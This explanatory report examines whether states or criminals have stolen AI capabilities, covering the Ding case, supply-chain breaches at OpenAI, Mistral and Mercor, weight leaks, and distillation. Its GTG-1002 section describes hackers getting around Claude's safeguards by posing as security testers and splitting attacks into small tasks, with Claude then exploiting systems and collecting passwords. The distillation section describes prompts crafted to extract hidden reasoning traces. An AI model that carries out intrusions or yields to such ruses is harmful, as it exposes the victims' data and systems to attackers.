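On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage. As quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he found no indication that any of Ding's Chinese colleagues had government ties, or that Ding intended to give the secrets to anyone in the government. Even the later evidence suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", so the charges might have failed even if they had been presented better.

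Ding's theft convictions stand. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reports that in June Chhabria found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that Chhabria thought the standard range of zero to six months didn't fully reflect how serious the theft was. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine.

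MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing. Prosecutors can also appeal against the acquittal. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network, which consists of five Chinese entities according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). The executive branch can impose sanctions without proof beyond reasonable doubt, so they don't prove the link to the state that the court found unproven.

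That leaves an insider who stole valuable designs for his own business. The Chinese government might well have benefited if Zhisuan had sold it a supercomputer based on them, and an intelligence analyst could reasonably worry about that without proof that would hold up in court. But neither the indictment nor the department's account of the trial describes Ding giving the files to Rongshu or to a state body. Prosecutors proved that he copied the designs, but nobody has publicly shown that anyone in China used them.

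Such cases are hard to prosecute even when the defendant is a state company. In July 2026 the United States dropped a 15-year-old economic espionage case, unrelated to AI, against the state-owned Pangang Group. The law firm Sidley remarks in *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* that criminal courts are often the hardest place to get a result. The number of convictions is therefore a poor measure of how often states steal.

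### Chinese hacking of technology companies

CrowdStrike attributes more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions on technology companies to China-linked groups and considers these groups the sector's greatest espionage threat. In its summary of the findings, it reasons that AI capabilities are "likely a high-value target" because China wants technological self-sufficiency. CrowdStrike makes a stronger claim in the headline of its announcement, which says that China "steals AI capabilities it can't build".

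CrowdStrike's examples are mostly about getting access. A group it calls Murky Panda tried common passwords on accounts at more than 340 organisations, most of them American and many outside the technology sector. CrowdStrike doesn't say how many accounts the group got into. Warp Panda got into North American technology companies through software flaws and kept its access. Sunrise Panda targeted the mail systems of technology companies in East and Southeast Asia, possibly to read government correspondence. The hackers may have targeted some of these companies mainly to reach their customers.

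CrowdStrike did not name any targeted companies, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese hackers pose biggest espionage threat to tech firms, CrowdStrike says*. CrowdStrike's announcement and summary do not mention any specific model, program or technique that Chinese hackers took from an AI developer. The 58% figure is good evidence that Chinese groups are trying hard to get into technology companies, but much weaker evidence that they have stolen AI capabilities. The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the report as "vilification and smears under the pretext of cybersecurity".

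### The GTG-1002 campaign

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into other organisations. It named the group GTG-1002 and attributed it with high confidence to the Chinese state. The hackers got around Claude's safeguards by claiming to work for security-testing companies and by splitting each attack into small, innocent-looking tasks. Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and collected passwords. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a few decisions in each attack.

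The hackers targeted about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. As many as four of the intrusions succeeded, according to Mint's *Chinese hackers used Anthropic’s AI to automate cyberattacks*, and in some of these the hackers stole sensitive information. In one, Claude searched internal databases and extracted the data independently. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* (2025) mistakenly reported in a subheading that the model infiltrated all 30 targets.

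Anthropic has not named the victims, so outsiders don't know whether any of them develops AI. The hackers used Claude as a tool in this campaign. They had access as customers, which let Anthropic see what they were doing and block their accounts. Nothing in Anthropic's description of the campaign suggests that they obtained Claude's weights or broke into Anthropic.

There are doubts about the rest of the account as well. Anthropic said it based the attribution on the hackers' infrastructure and other clues, but no independent agency had confirmed it at the time of the announcement, and the Chinese embassy called it "unfounded speculation". Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which is concerned with the risks of AI, praised the company's openness but asked how it had noticed the attack and identified the group as Chinese-backed. Anthropic also acknowledged that Claude sometimes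 invented passwords, according to BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025), so the attack was highly automated but not fully reliable. Anthropic sells AI agents, as the Associated Press' *Anthropic warns of AI-driven hacking campaign linked to China* (2025) pointed out, which gives it some commercial interest in showing how capable they are, although announcing that spies have misused a product is an unusual way to promote it.

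### Artex and the US agencies

The New York Times report of 4 December 2026 about the hacking tool Artex concerns government agencies, not AI developers, but similar attacks could reach companies too. According to Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex*, a Chinese engineer released Artex in the summer of 2026 to help organisations test their defences, and attackers then adopted it. The tool tries known, unpatched flaws on many targets in quick succession. The FBI warned in November that intruders using it had sometimes gained privileged access to a network in under three hours.

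The Times linked Artex to suspected intrusions into the FBI's National Crime Information Center and systems at the Agriculture Department. A breach at the CIA affected an unclassified system for analysing publicly available information, and a US official told the Associated Press that it had exposed no classified information. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* reports that investigators had not established whether the hackers got anything particularly sensitive.

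US officials speaking to the newspaper blamed China, but the FBI's public alert didn't attribute these breaches to China or connect them to Artex. Microsoft has reported that a China-aligned group used Artex against hundreds of organisations, but this doesn't show that the same group attacked the agencies. Artex is open source, and by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 of its control panels exposed on the internet, so its use reveals very little about who was behind an attack.

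The Chinese embassy again denied involvement and accused its critics of using cybersecurity to smear China. Beijing would presumably deny a real operation in much the same words as a false accusation, so its denials are weak evidence either way. President Trump responded, "We spy on China, they spy on us," which is almost an argument for treating the claim as routine.

### Has a state stolen a frontier model?

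No government, court or security firm has publicly confirmed in any of these cases that a state took the weights of a *frontier model*, one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Ding took infrastructure designs, CrowdStrike counted intrusions, Anthropic described the misuse of a model through ordinary accounts, and the Artex reports concern government systems. According to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, the Financial Times reported in December 2026 that security reviews had rated AI developers vulnerable to state-backed hackers, but that rating doesn't show that anything was stolen.

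How reassuring this is depends on how likely a theft is to become public. A company has to notice it first. Google took 19 months to find an employee's uploads, even though he used Google's own cloud service under his own account. Skilled state hackers would presumably be harder to detect.

A company that does notice has reasons to keep quiet. The news could frighten customers and investors, invite lawsuits and show other attackers where to look. Anthropic says it limits what it publishes about its security controls for this last reason. A government that learns of the theft from its own spies may not want to reveal how it knows. Even when companies report attacks, they often leave out the victims' names, as Anthropic and CrowdStrike did. A state that had stolen a model could also use it for intelligence work on its own computers, where nobody outside would see it.

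There are also reasons to expect news of a serious theft to leak. Many people at the developer and in government would learn of it, and US officials have publicly accused China on less evidence. They have also accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, which those companies would have less need to do if they had the weights. This is fairly weak evidence against such a theft, however, because an intelligence service might not share a stolen model with companies.

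Some invented numbers show how the two sets of reasons combine. Suppose that, before looking at the public record, someone puts the chance that a state has stolen a frontier model at 20%, and thinks such a theft would have had a 30% chance of becoming public by now. The probability of an undisclosed theft is then 0.20 × 0.70, or 14%, and the probability of no theft is 80%. Given that no theft has become public, the chance that one happened is 14 ÷ (14 + 80), or about 15%, only five percentage points below the starting estimate. If a theft would have had a 90% chance of becoming public, the estimate would fall to about 2%. People who disagree about what the absence of a public case means therefore mostly disagree about how well companies detect intrusions and how often they disclose them.

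## Which code and weights have escaped through crime, suppliers and mistakes?

AI developers have also lost code, weights and internal discussions in cases with no known link to a state. Criminals stole credentials from employees' computers, people with authorized access to a model passed it on, and Anthropic accidentally published the source code of one of its products. An intelligence service could probably have obtained most of this material, and could have downloaded some of it.

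### The TanStack attack at OpenAI

On 11 May 2026, the criminal gang TeamPCP got malicious code into TanStack, a collection of free software for building user interfaces. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* reports that the gang exploited weaknesses in TanStack's publishing process to release 84 malicious files across 42 packages. The wider campaign hit more than 170 packages that day, including some from other projects. The malware was a worm, a self-spreading program, that searched developers' computers for passwords and keys.

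The worm infected two devices belonging to OpenAI employees. According to OpenAI, the attackers then got into some of the internal source code repositories that the two employees could open and copied "limited credential material". OpenAI says they took no other information or code, and that it found no sign that anyone had used the credentials.

This is easier to believe because the malware was built to collect passwords and was unlikely to copy a training pipeline. But a spy with the same access could also have read the code. OpenAI hasn't said what the repositories contained, apart from the certificates for signing its Windows, Mac, iPhone and Android applications.

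It replaced all of those certificates, so Mac users, who had just updated their applications because of the Axios compromise, had to update them again by 12 June.

OpenAI was phasing in a waiting period for new packages and hadn't yet applied it to the two devices the worm infected. The company said the new settings would have prevented the download.

### What TeamPCP claims to have taken from Mistral

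The same campaign reached Mistral, a French AI company, through one developer's device. The worm then spread to the software kit that customers use to connect their programs to Mistral's models. According to Mistral's advisory (2026), the poisoned JavaScript versions couldn't run their malicious code because they referred to a missing file. The Python version, which was available for a few hours, did work and collected credentials from Linux computers that loaded it.

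Within days, someone using TeamPCP's name offered Mistral's internal code for sale on a hacking forum. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that the seller claimed to have about 450 repositories, totaling five gigabytes, with code for training, fine-tuning, testing and running models. The seller asked for about $25,000, negotiable, and said that only one buyer would get the files and that Mistral could bid. The seller also threatened to publish everything for free if nobody bought the files within a week.

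Mistral confirmed much less. Its advisory reports "no impact on Mistral global infrastructure" and doesn't mention stolen repositories. But in a statement to BleepingComputer, a security news site, the company acknowledged that the attackers had compromised a system for managing code. It said the affected data was not part of its core repositories, and its hosted services, user data and research environments were safe. When the offer appeared, there was no public evidence that the files were genuine, according to Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack*.

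Some code probably left Mistral, since the company said which repositories the affected data came from. It's much less clear whether a rival could learn anything important from it. Mistral used the word "core", which could reasonably exclude experimental training code.

The claimed five gigabytes is too small to include a large model's weights. At one byte per parameter, it would hold at most five billion parameters. Spread over 450 repositories, it averages about 11 megabytes each, which is plausible for code.

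### The breach at Mercor

Developers also share their methods with suppliers, whose computers they don't control. Mercor, a startup, recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

The attack on Mercor began when a gang called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws. Mercor used LiteLLM, a free library that connects applications to AI services, and LiteLLM's developers used Trivy to check its code. The compromise let the gang obtain a LiteLLM maintainer's credentials and upload two malicious versions of the library. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says these were available for about 40 minutes on 24 March 2026. They collected cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials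 from the computers that installed them.

Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. It published samples that appeared to include internal messages, support tickets and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor did not answer Nolan's specific questions about these claims.

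The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents, based on court filings and the hackers' own claims. The breach may have exposed the personal details of more than 40,000 people.

It isn't certain who carried out the theft. GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill* says TeamPCP is more likely to be responsible than the Lapsus$ name suggests. Researchers at the security firm Wiz say TeamPCP had recently begun working with Lapsus$, so the two gangs may have divided the work.

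The AI companies worried most about what the files might reveal about training. A developer that orders data from Mercor presumably has to explain which questions the experts should write, how they should grade a model's answers and which mistakes matter most. Together, these instructions would describe a good part of the developer's post-training, the source of much recent progress. According to The Next Web, the breach may have exposed data selection criteria, labelling rules and training strategies. Because Mercor works for several competitors, one theft could expose all of them. But nobody has publicly confirmed that the stolen files contained any client's instructions.

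AI News' *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026) reproduces a Wired report in which two unnamed sources said Meta had paused all its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going. Meta's decision suggests it had given Mercor something worth protecting. It doesn't show that the hackers got it, since a cautious customer would stop sending files before knowing whether they had.

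LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after the March attack, adding isolated environments and stronger checks. On 21 October 2026, the new process built, signed and published a malicious version, according to LiteLLM. A customer who checked the signature would have found it valid.

### Two sets of weights that authorised users let out

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a language model whose weights it licensed only to researchers it approved case by case. VentureBeat reports that the model leaked on the forum 4chan a week later, giving developers around the world full access to a model of this class for the first time. The full model was shared over BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central server that Meta could have asked to remove it.

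*Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023) reproduces a letter in which two US senators put "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta should have known the model would spread, given how few protections it had. They also asked how many researchers had received the weights and how Meta had vetted them. The criticism is fair, because a file sent to many outsiders stays secret only if all of them protect it.

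Mistral had a model leaked in much the same way in January 2024. An unknown user posted the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model called Miqu on 4chan. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked it, according to VentureBeat. The file was a quantised copy, which stores each parameter less precisely to save space. At half a byte per parameter, for example, a model of this size takes up 35 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick.

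Mensch called the leaked model an old one, which Mistral had trained on top of Meta's Llama 2. But The Decoder reports that in most early user tests, it equalled or beat Mixtral, the best model Mistral had openly released. On one benchmark, only GPT-4 did better.

The leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a company trace a file's source. Watermarks may discourage customers from leaking a model, but a company can't use them to recover one that has leaked.

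No one needed to break into Meta or Mistral to get these weights. Defences that watch for unusually large transfers out of a data centre are little help when the company itself sends the file to a customer. Companies can avoid this kind of loss by letting outsiders use the model through an API instead, as the senators suggested to Meta.

### Anthropic's accidental release of Claude Code

On 31 March 2026, the day of the Axios compromise, Anthropic released version 2.1.88 of its programming tool Claude Code with a source map included by mistake. Companies usually publish such programs in a compressed form that is hard for people to read, and a source map links that form back to the original code. The Hacker News (2026) reports that anyone could use the map to recover nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines of code.

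The security researcher Chaofan Shou found the source map file that exposed Claude Code's source code and posted about it on X. Within hours, people had copied the code to several public repositories, which tens of thousands of users had bookmarked or copied, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said the leak exposed no customer data or credentials. It was the second such leak in about a year, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code*.

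Claude Code runs on the user's computer and sends requests to a model on Anthropic's servers, so the leak exposed neither the model's weights nor the code that trained it. It did let competitors study how Anthropic gets a model to plan and carry out programming work, which is valuable to them. A patient engineer could already have learned some of this from the compressed program on every customer's machine.

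### Unauthorised access to Claude Mythos

Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release because the model was so good at finding security flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic gave access to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so they could strengthen their defences first.

A private group on the chat service Discord, whose members look for information about unreleased models, gained access to Anthropic's model Mythos on the day of the announcement. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access and guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor.

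If this is right, material from the Mercor breach helped outsiders gain access to a restricted model within weeks. It is the only case here in which a theft from one company reportedly helped outsiders reach another company's model. It also suggests that seemingly trivial details, such as how a company names its systems or where it places them, can be worth stealing.

The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, so the access was probably real. Bloomberg reported that the members had used Mythos regularly, though not for cyberattacks. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that the problem went any further. There is no sign that the group copied the weights. It could use the model only until Anthropic cut off its access, and Anthropic could in principle see its prompts.

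David Lindner, security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that if a random online group could get in, "it's already been breached by China". He said thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. That is a good reason to think a Chinese intelligence service could have reached the model, but Lindner offered no evidence that one did.

### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

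In early 2023, a hacker broke into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the hacker took details of how the company designed its AI technology, but didn't get into the systems where it builds and keeps its models. Jackson's account draws on anonymous sources who spoke to the New York Times.

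The hacker took OpenAI employees' conversations about algorithms, which may have included useful insights. Their value depends on what people had written, which OpenAI hasn't published. Much office conversation would be useless to a competitor, but an engineer's remark that an approach had failed could save one months of work.

In April 2023, OpenAI told its staff and board that a hacker had breached the company, but it did not tell the public or the FBI. It reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer or partner information. It also believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, according to SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI*. Fortune (2024) reports that the breach led an employee, Leopold Aschenbrenner, to write to the board.

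The public learned of the intrusion from the New York Times in July 2024, 15 months after OpenAI's staff did. The case is evidence on how often thefts from AI developers become known. As the sceptics would expect, OpenAI noticed the intrusion and chose not to tell the public. But the whole company knew, and the story eventually came out. A theft known only to a few security staff might have stayed secret much longer.

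OpenAI's judgement about the hacker also rested on its own investigation, without help from the FBI. An intelligence service could probably pass as a lone hacker, so "no known ties" does not rule out a state's involvement. Still, no one has produced evidence of it.

### The losses side by side

| Date | Asset | Cause | Actor | Confirmed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | OpenAI's internal discussions | Intrusion into a staff forum | A private individual, in OpenAI's view | Forum discussions; OpenAI says no source code |
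| Early 2023 | LLaMA weights | Distribution to approved researchers | Unknown | The full model |
| January 2024 | Weights of an older Mistral model | Early access for customers | A customer's employee | The model, in quantised form |
| March 2026 | Mercor's data, perhaps with clients' training methods | Poisoned LiteLLM library | TeamPCP for the library; Lapsus$ claims the data | A breach, but Mercor has not confirmed what the hackers took |
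| March 2026 | Claude Code source code | Packaging error | Anthropic itself | More than 512,000 lines |
| April 2026 | Use of Claude Mythos Preview | A contractor's access and a guessed location | Private Discord group | None confirmed by Anthropic; the group showed Bloomberg that it had access |
| May 2026 | OpenAI's code repositories | Poisoned TanStack packages | TeamPCP | Limited credentials |
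| May 2026 | Mistral's code repositories | Poisoned TanStack packages | TeamPCP | Unspecified data outside the "core" repositories |

The confirmed losses are modest. The two sets of weights belonged to models that companies have long surpassed, and the Claude Code leak exposed a product rather than a training method. Outsiders know least about the files from Mercor and Mistral, which could matter most to a competitor.

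### How a state could get hold of them

No public evidence shows that a state obtained any of these assets through these lapses. The simplest way for one to do so would presumably be to pay. The $25,000 that TeamPCP wanted for Mistral's code is less than two months of the salary that a Chinese startup offered Linwei Ding. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the gang also advertised about 4,000 internal repositories of GitHub, the code-hosting company, for at least $50,000. TeamPCP later said that someone had offered $95,000, according to MyBroadband's *Github hacked, bidding war for source code at R1.6 million* (2026).

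In *TeamPCP Interview Transcript*, a self-described member of the gang told Yalon that its sales policy was "First come, first served". Nobody has verified who he is, and the transcript is a machine translation, but the gang's advertisements fit what he says. A seller like this has little reason to ask whom a buyer works for. An intelligence service could buy through a middleman, and if the sale were exclusive, the files might never appear in public again.

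Buying from the gang has drawbacks. The gang could be lying about what it has, and its advertisement warns the victim, which can then change its passwords and look for weaknesses that the code might reveal. But a company can't make a training method secret again once a competitor has read it.

Anyone could download LLaMA, Miqu or the Claude Code files from public sources for free, leaving hardly any trace. Some of the people who downloaded them probably work for governments, but nobody knows how many.

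The closest documented case involves weights that Meta released on purpose. The Japan Times (2024) reports that in June 2024, six Chinese researchers from three institutions described ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting military decisions. Two of the institutions belong to the Chinese army's leading research body. RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025) confirms that the researchers built the tool on Llama 2 13B, which was already openly available. This shows that army-linked researchers will adapt a foreign model they can download. They would probably do the same with a leaked model if it were better than the open alternatives.

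A state could use stolen credentials to reach material that hasn't leaked. TeamPCP used them to get from Trivy to LiteLLM, and attackers probably got into Mercor with credentials that LiteLLM's malicious versions collected. A government could buy working passwords from such a gang, or an intelligence service could monitor the gang's servers and copy the passwords. North Korea's hackers don't need a gang's help, since they poisoned Axios themselves in the same month.

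North Korea might also use Mercor's personal data. The hackers claim to have identity documents and recorded interviews of professionals who already work in AI, and North Korean IT workers could apply for jobs under those names. No public case shows them doing so.

The man Yalon interviewed said that TeamPCP gives priority to large organisations and to credentials that are about to expire. A state that bought credentials would also have to use them before they expired or were replaced, if only to set up another way in. OpenAI says it replaced every credential in the repositories that the TanStack attackers reached, so those should now be useless to anyone who bought them.

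## Can a capability be copied without breaking in?

Anyone with an account can collect a model's answers, whereas copying its weights takes a break-in, an insider or a careless customer. A competitor can train its own model on those answers, a technique called distillation. US officials describe Chinese companies' use of distillation as malicious extraction on an industrial scale, while Chinese officials call it normal practice.

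### How distillation works

The more capable model is the teacher and the one in training is the student. The student's developer prepares a large set of questions and tasks, sends them to the teacher and keeps the useful answers. The developer then trains the student to predict those answers token by token.

In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described building a small training set for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B from the answers of OpenAI's o1 model. They selected about 5,000 answers and translated them with another OpenAI model, which gave them 10,750 examples in two languages. Their paper was one of more than 300 Chinese documents that Reuters reviewed for The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because a company pays for an expensive answer once and can train on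 it repeatedly.

The word used to mean something narrower. In the method that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean published in 2015, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to all the possible answers. Customers of a commercial model don't see enough of those probabilities to do this. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, therefore prefers to describe today's practice as training on synthetic data, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

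The most useful output to collect is the reasoning trace, the intermediate steps a reasoning model writes before its answer. Developers hide or summarise these traces, and companies that want them try to trick the model into writing them out. Anthropic caught one company testing more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick. Most failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw that let researchers move reasoning traces between OpenAI's models.

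A model's size heavily affects how much it gains from training on another model's outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with Qwen models trained on R1's outputs. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 71.5% on GPQA, a test of advanced science. The Qwen model with 32 billion parameters came fairly close, at 72.6% and 62.1%, but the one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9% and 33.8%.

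The student's developer gets none of the teacher's weights or training code. It still needs a base model, chips and a training pipeline, and it can't learn from the answers how the teacher's developer chose its data. It mostly gets the teacher's behaviour on the kinds of task it asked about. Anthropic says the gains can spread further. It reports that in its own research, students became better at dangerous biological and cyber tasks even when the exchanges contained little about them, but it gives no figures. It also says its safeguards against misuse don't carry over to the student.

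Some researchers have tried to recover the weights themselves through a public interface, but they have got only small pieces, so a thief who wants the whole model still has to copy the file. Carlini, Paleka, Dvijotham and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, worked out the last layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20 by comparing many of the probabilities that some interfaces returned along with the text. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make this harder. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, extracted another mathematical property from small models, but considered the method infeasible for models of commercial size. The 2026 work on memorised texts gives only a lower limit on a model's size.

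### What Anthropic and the US agencies allege

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax got around this through resellers. Together they made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

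Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports much larger figures. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone, with a peak of nearly three million a day.

| Company | Exchanges disclosed in February 2026 | Exchanges disclosed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
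| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Z.AI (also called Zhipu) | Not named | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count; secretly ran a reseller |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count; bought transcripts from resellers |

All the counts are minimums, and they cover different periods, so they are a poor guide to which company distilled most.

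The exchange counts also overstate the amount of training data. Z.AI used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its research infrastructure. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, passed off its answers as their own models' work, and kept exchanges for training.

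Anthropic had published an earlier count for Alibaba, which Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* gives as 28.8 million exchanges from 22 April to 5 June. If the two counts are comparable, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came in the last eight weeks of the later period, or about 2.2 million a day. That average is consistent with the reported peak.

Two days before Anthropic's September disclosure, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued their joint advisory. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The models they list include versions of Claude, GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' AI development.

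The agencies claim only that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns. Reuters found that Chinese policy documents encourage distillation in industry but don't instruct companies to distil American models. One person told Reuters that developers had recently asked the industry regulator what counts as ordinary use of foreign models, so officials probably know about the practice by now.

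One of Anthropic's findings is evidence that the Chinese government did not direct the campaign. The requests that Moonshot forwarded to Claude included surveillance data from cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military sites, and Anthropic thinks the user was probably affiliated with the Chinese army. A government running the campaign is unlikely to have wanted that data sent to an American company.

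### Which claims can outsiders check?

Anthropic attributed the February campaigns using internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. Some of the account data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Only Anthropic and its partners can see these records, so outsiders have to take the counts and the names largely on trust. OpenAI and Google have made similar complaints, which lends Anthropic's claims some support, although all three companies would benefit from action against cheaper Chinese rivals. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI didn't immediately respond to questions about the advisory, according to the Associated Press article *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*.

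The published papers are easier to check. They show that Chinese researchers, including some at Alibaba, have trained models on OpenAI's outputs. They don't show the scale of the practice, or that anyone used false accounts. Some Chinese models have also introduced themselves as Claude. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert attributes this to training on Claude's outputs. A model could also pick up a few such phrases from the public web.

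Outsiders can also check the advisory's dates, and some don't match the models' release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but Sonnet 4.5 would still fall outside the period they give. The error looks more like careless drafting than invention, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory's details.

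The agencies also say that Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came too late to have affected K3. Moonshot has denied that any of K3's gains came from distillation and credits changes to the model's architecture, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

### Is it theft?

Anthropic and the US agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Anthropic and the agencies object to distilling someone else's model without permission and deceiving the owner to do it.

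People don't normally call breaking a company's terms of use theft. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors, but distillation itself isn't illegal, as The Straits Times points out. American academics and builders of open models used to worry about the same terms, but according to Interconnects, the worry died down in 2024 and nobody had taken action against the smaller developers. It is harder for companies to present a rule as a matter of principle when they enforce it only against some of those who break it.

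Other parts of the alleged conduct are easier to condemn. Anthropic says the resellers open accounts with false identities and stolen credit cards, and use API keys stolen from other customers. That is fraud and theft, though the direct victims are often the owners of the cards and keys. It's less clear how much the AI companies knew about where a reseller got its accounts.

Hidden reasoning traces are the hardest case. A developer that hides them is trying to keep a secret, and a competitor that uses deceptive prompts to extract them is bypassing that protection. Extracting them is much closer to taking a trade secret than saving ordinary answers is, and a court might well treat it differently.

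US officials have been fairly careful about calling distillation theft. In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions for distillation attacks that "cross the line into IP theft", which suggests that some distillation attacks do not cross it. At talks in Chengdu that month, US Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators that some distillation could amount to IP theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as standard and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitment. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the United States had not put any Chinese company on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, over distillation.

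China's Commerce Ministry replied to the advisory on 9 September. According to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry called the accusation baseless and said distillation is a neutral method that companies everywhere use. It accused the United States of double standards, saying that American companies extensively distil Chinese models, and objected to the geographical restrictions in American companies' terms. It also threatened countermeasures if Washington uses distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies. The Foreign Ministry told the United States not to make "unfounded accusations or smears".

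The charge of double standards has some merit. The American company Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early post-training of its model Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*. But Moonshot had released K2.5 openly, so Thinking Machines had a legal way to do this. The ministry could reasonably answer that American companies are free to be as open. Its statement doesn't mention false accounts or stolen keys, though, and the neutrality of the technique doesn't excuse using them.

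### How much of China's progress does it explain?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) describes distillation as useful but "far from being the primary driver" of progress at Chinese labs.

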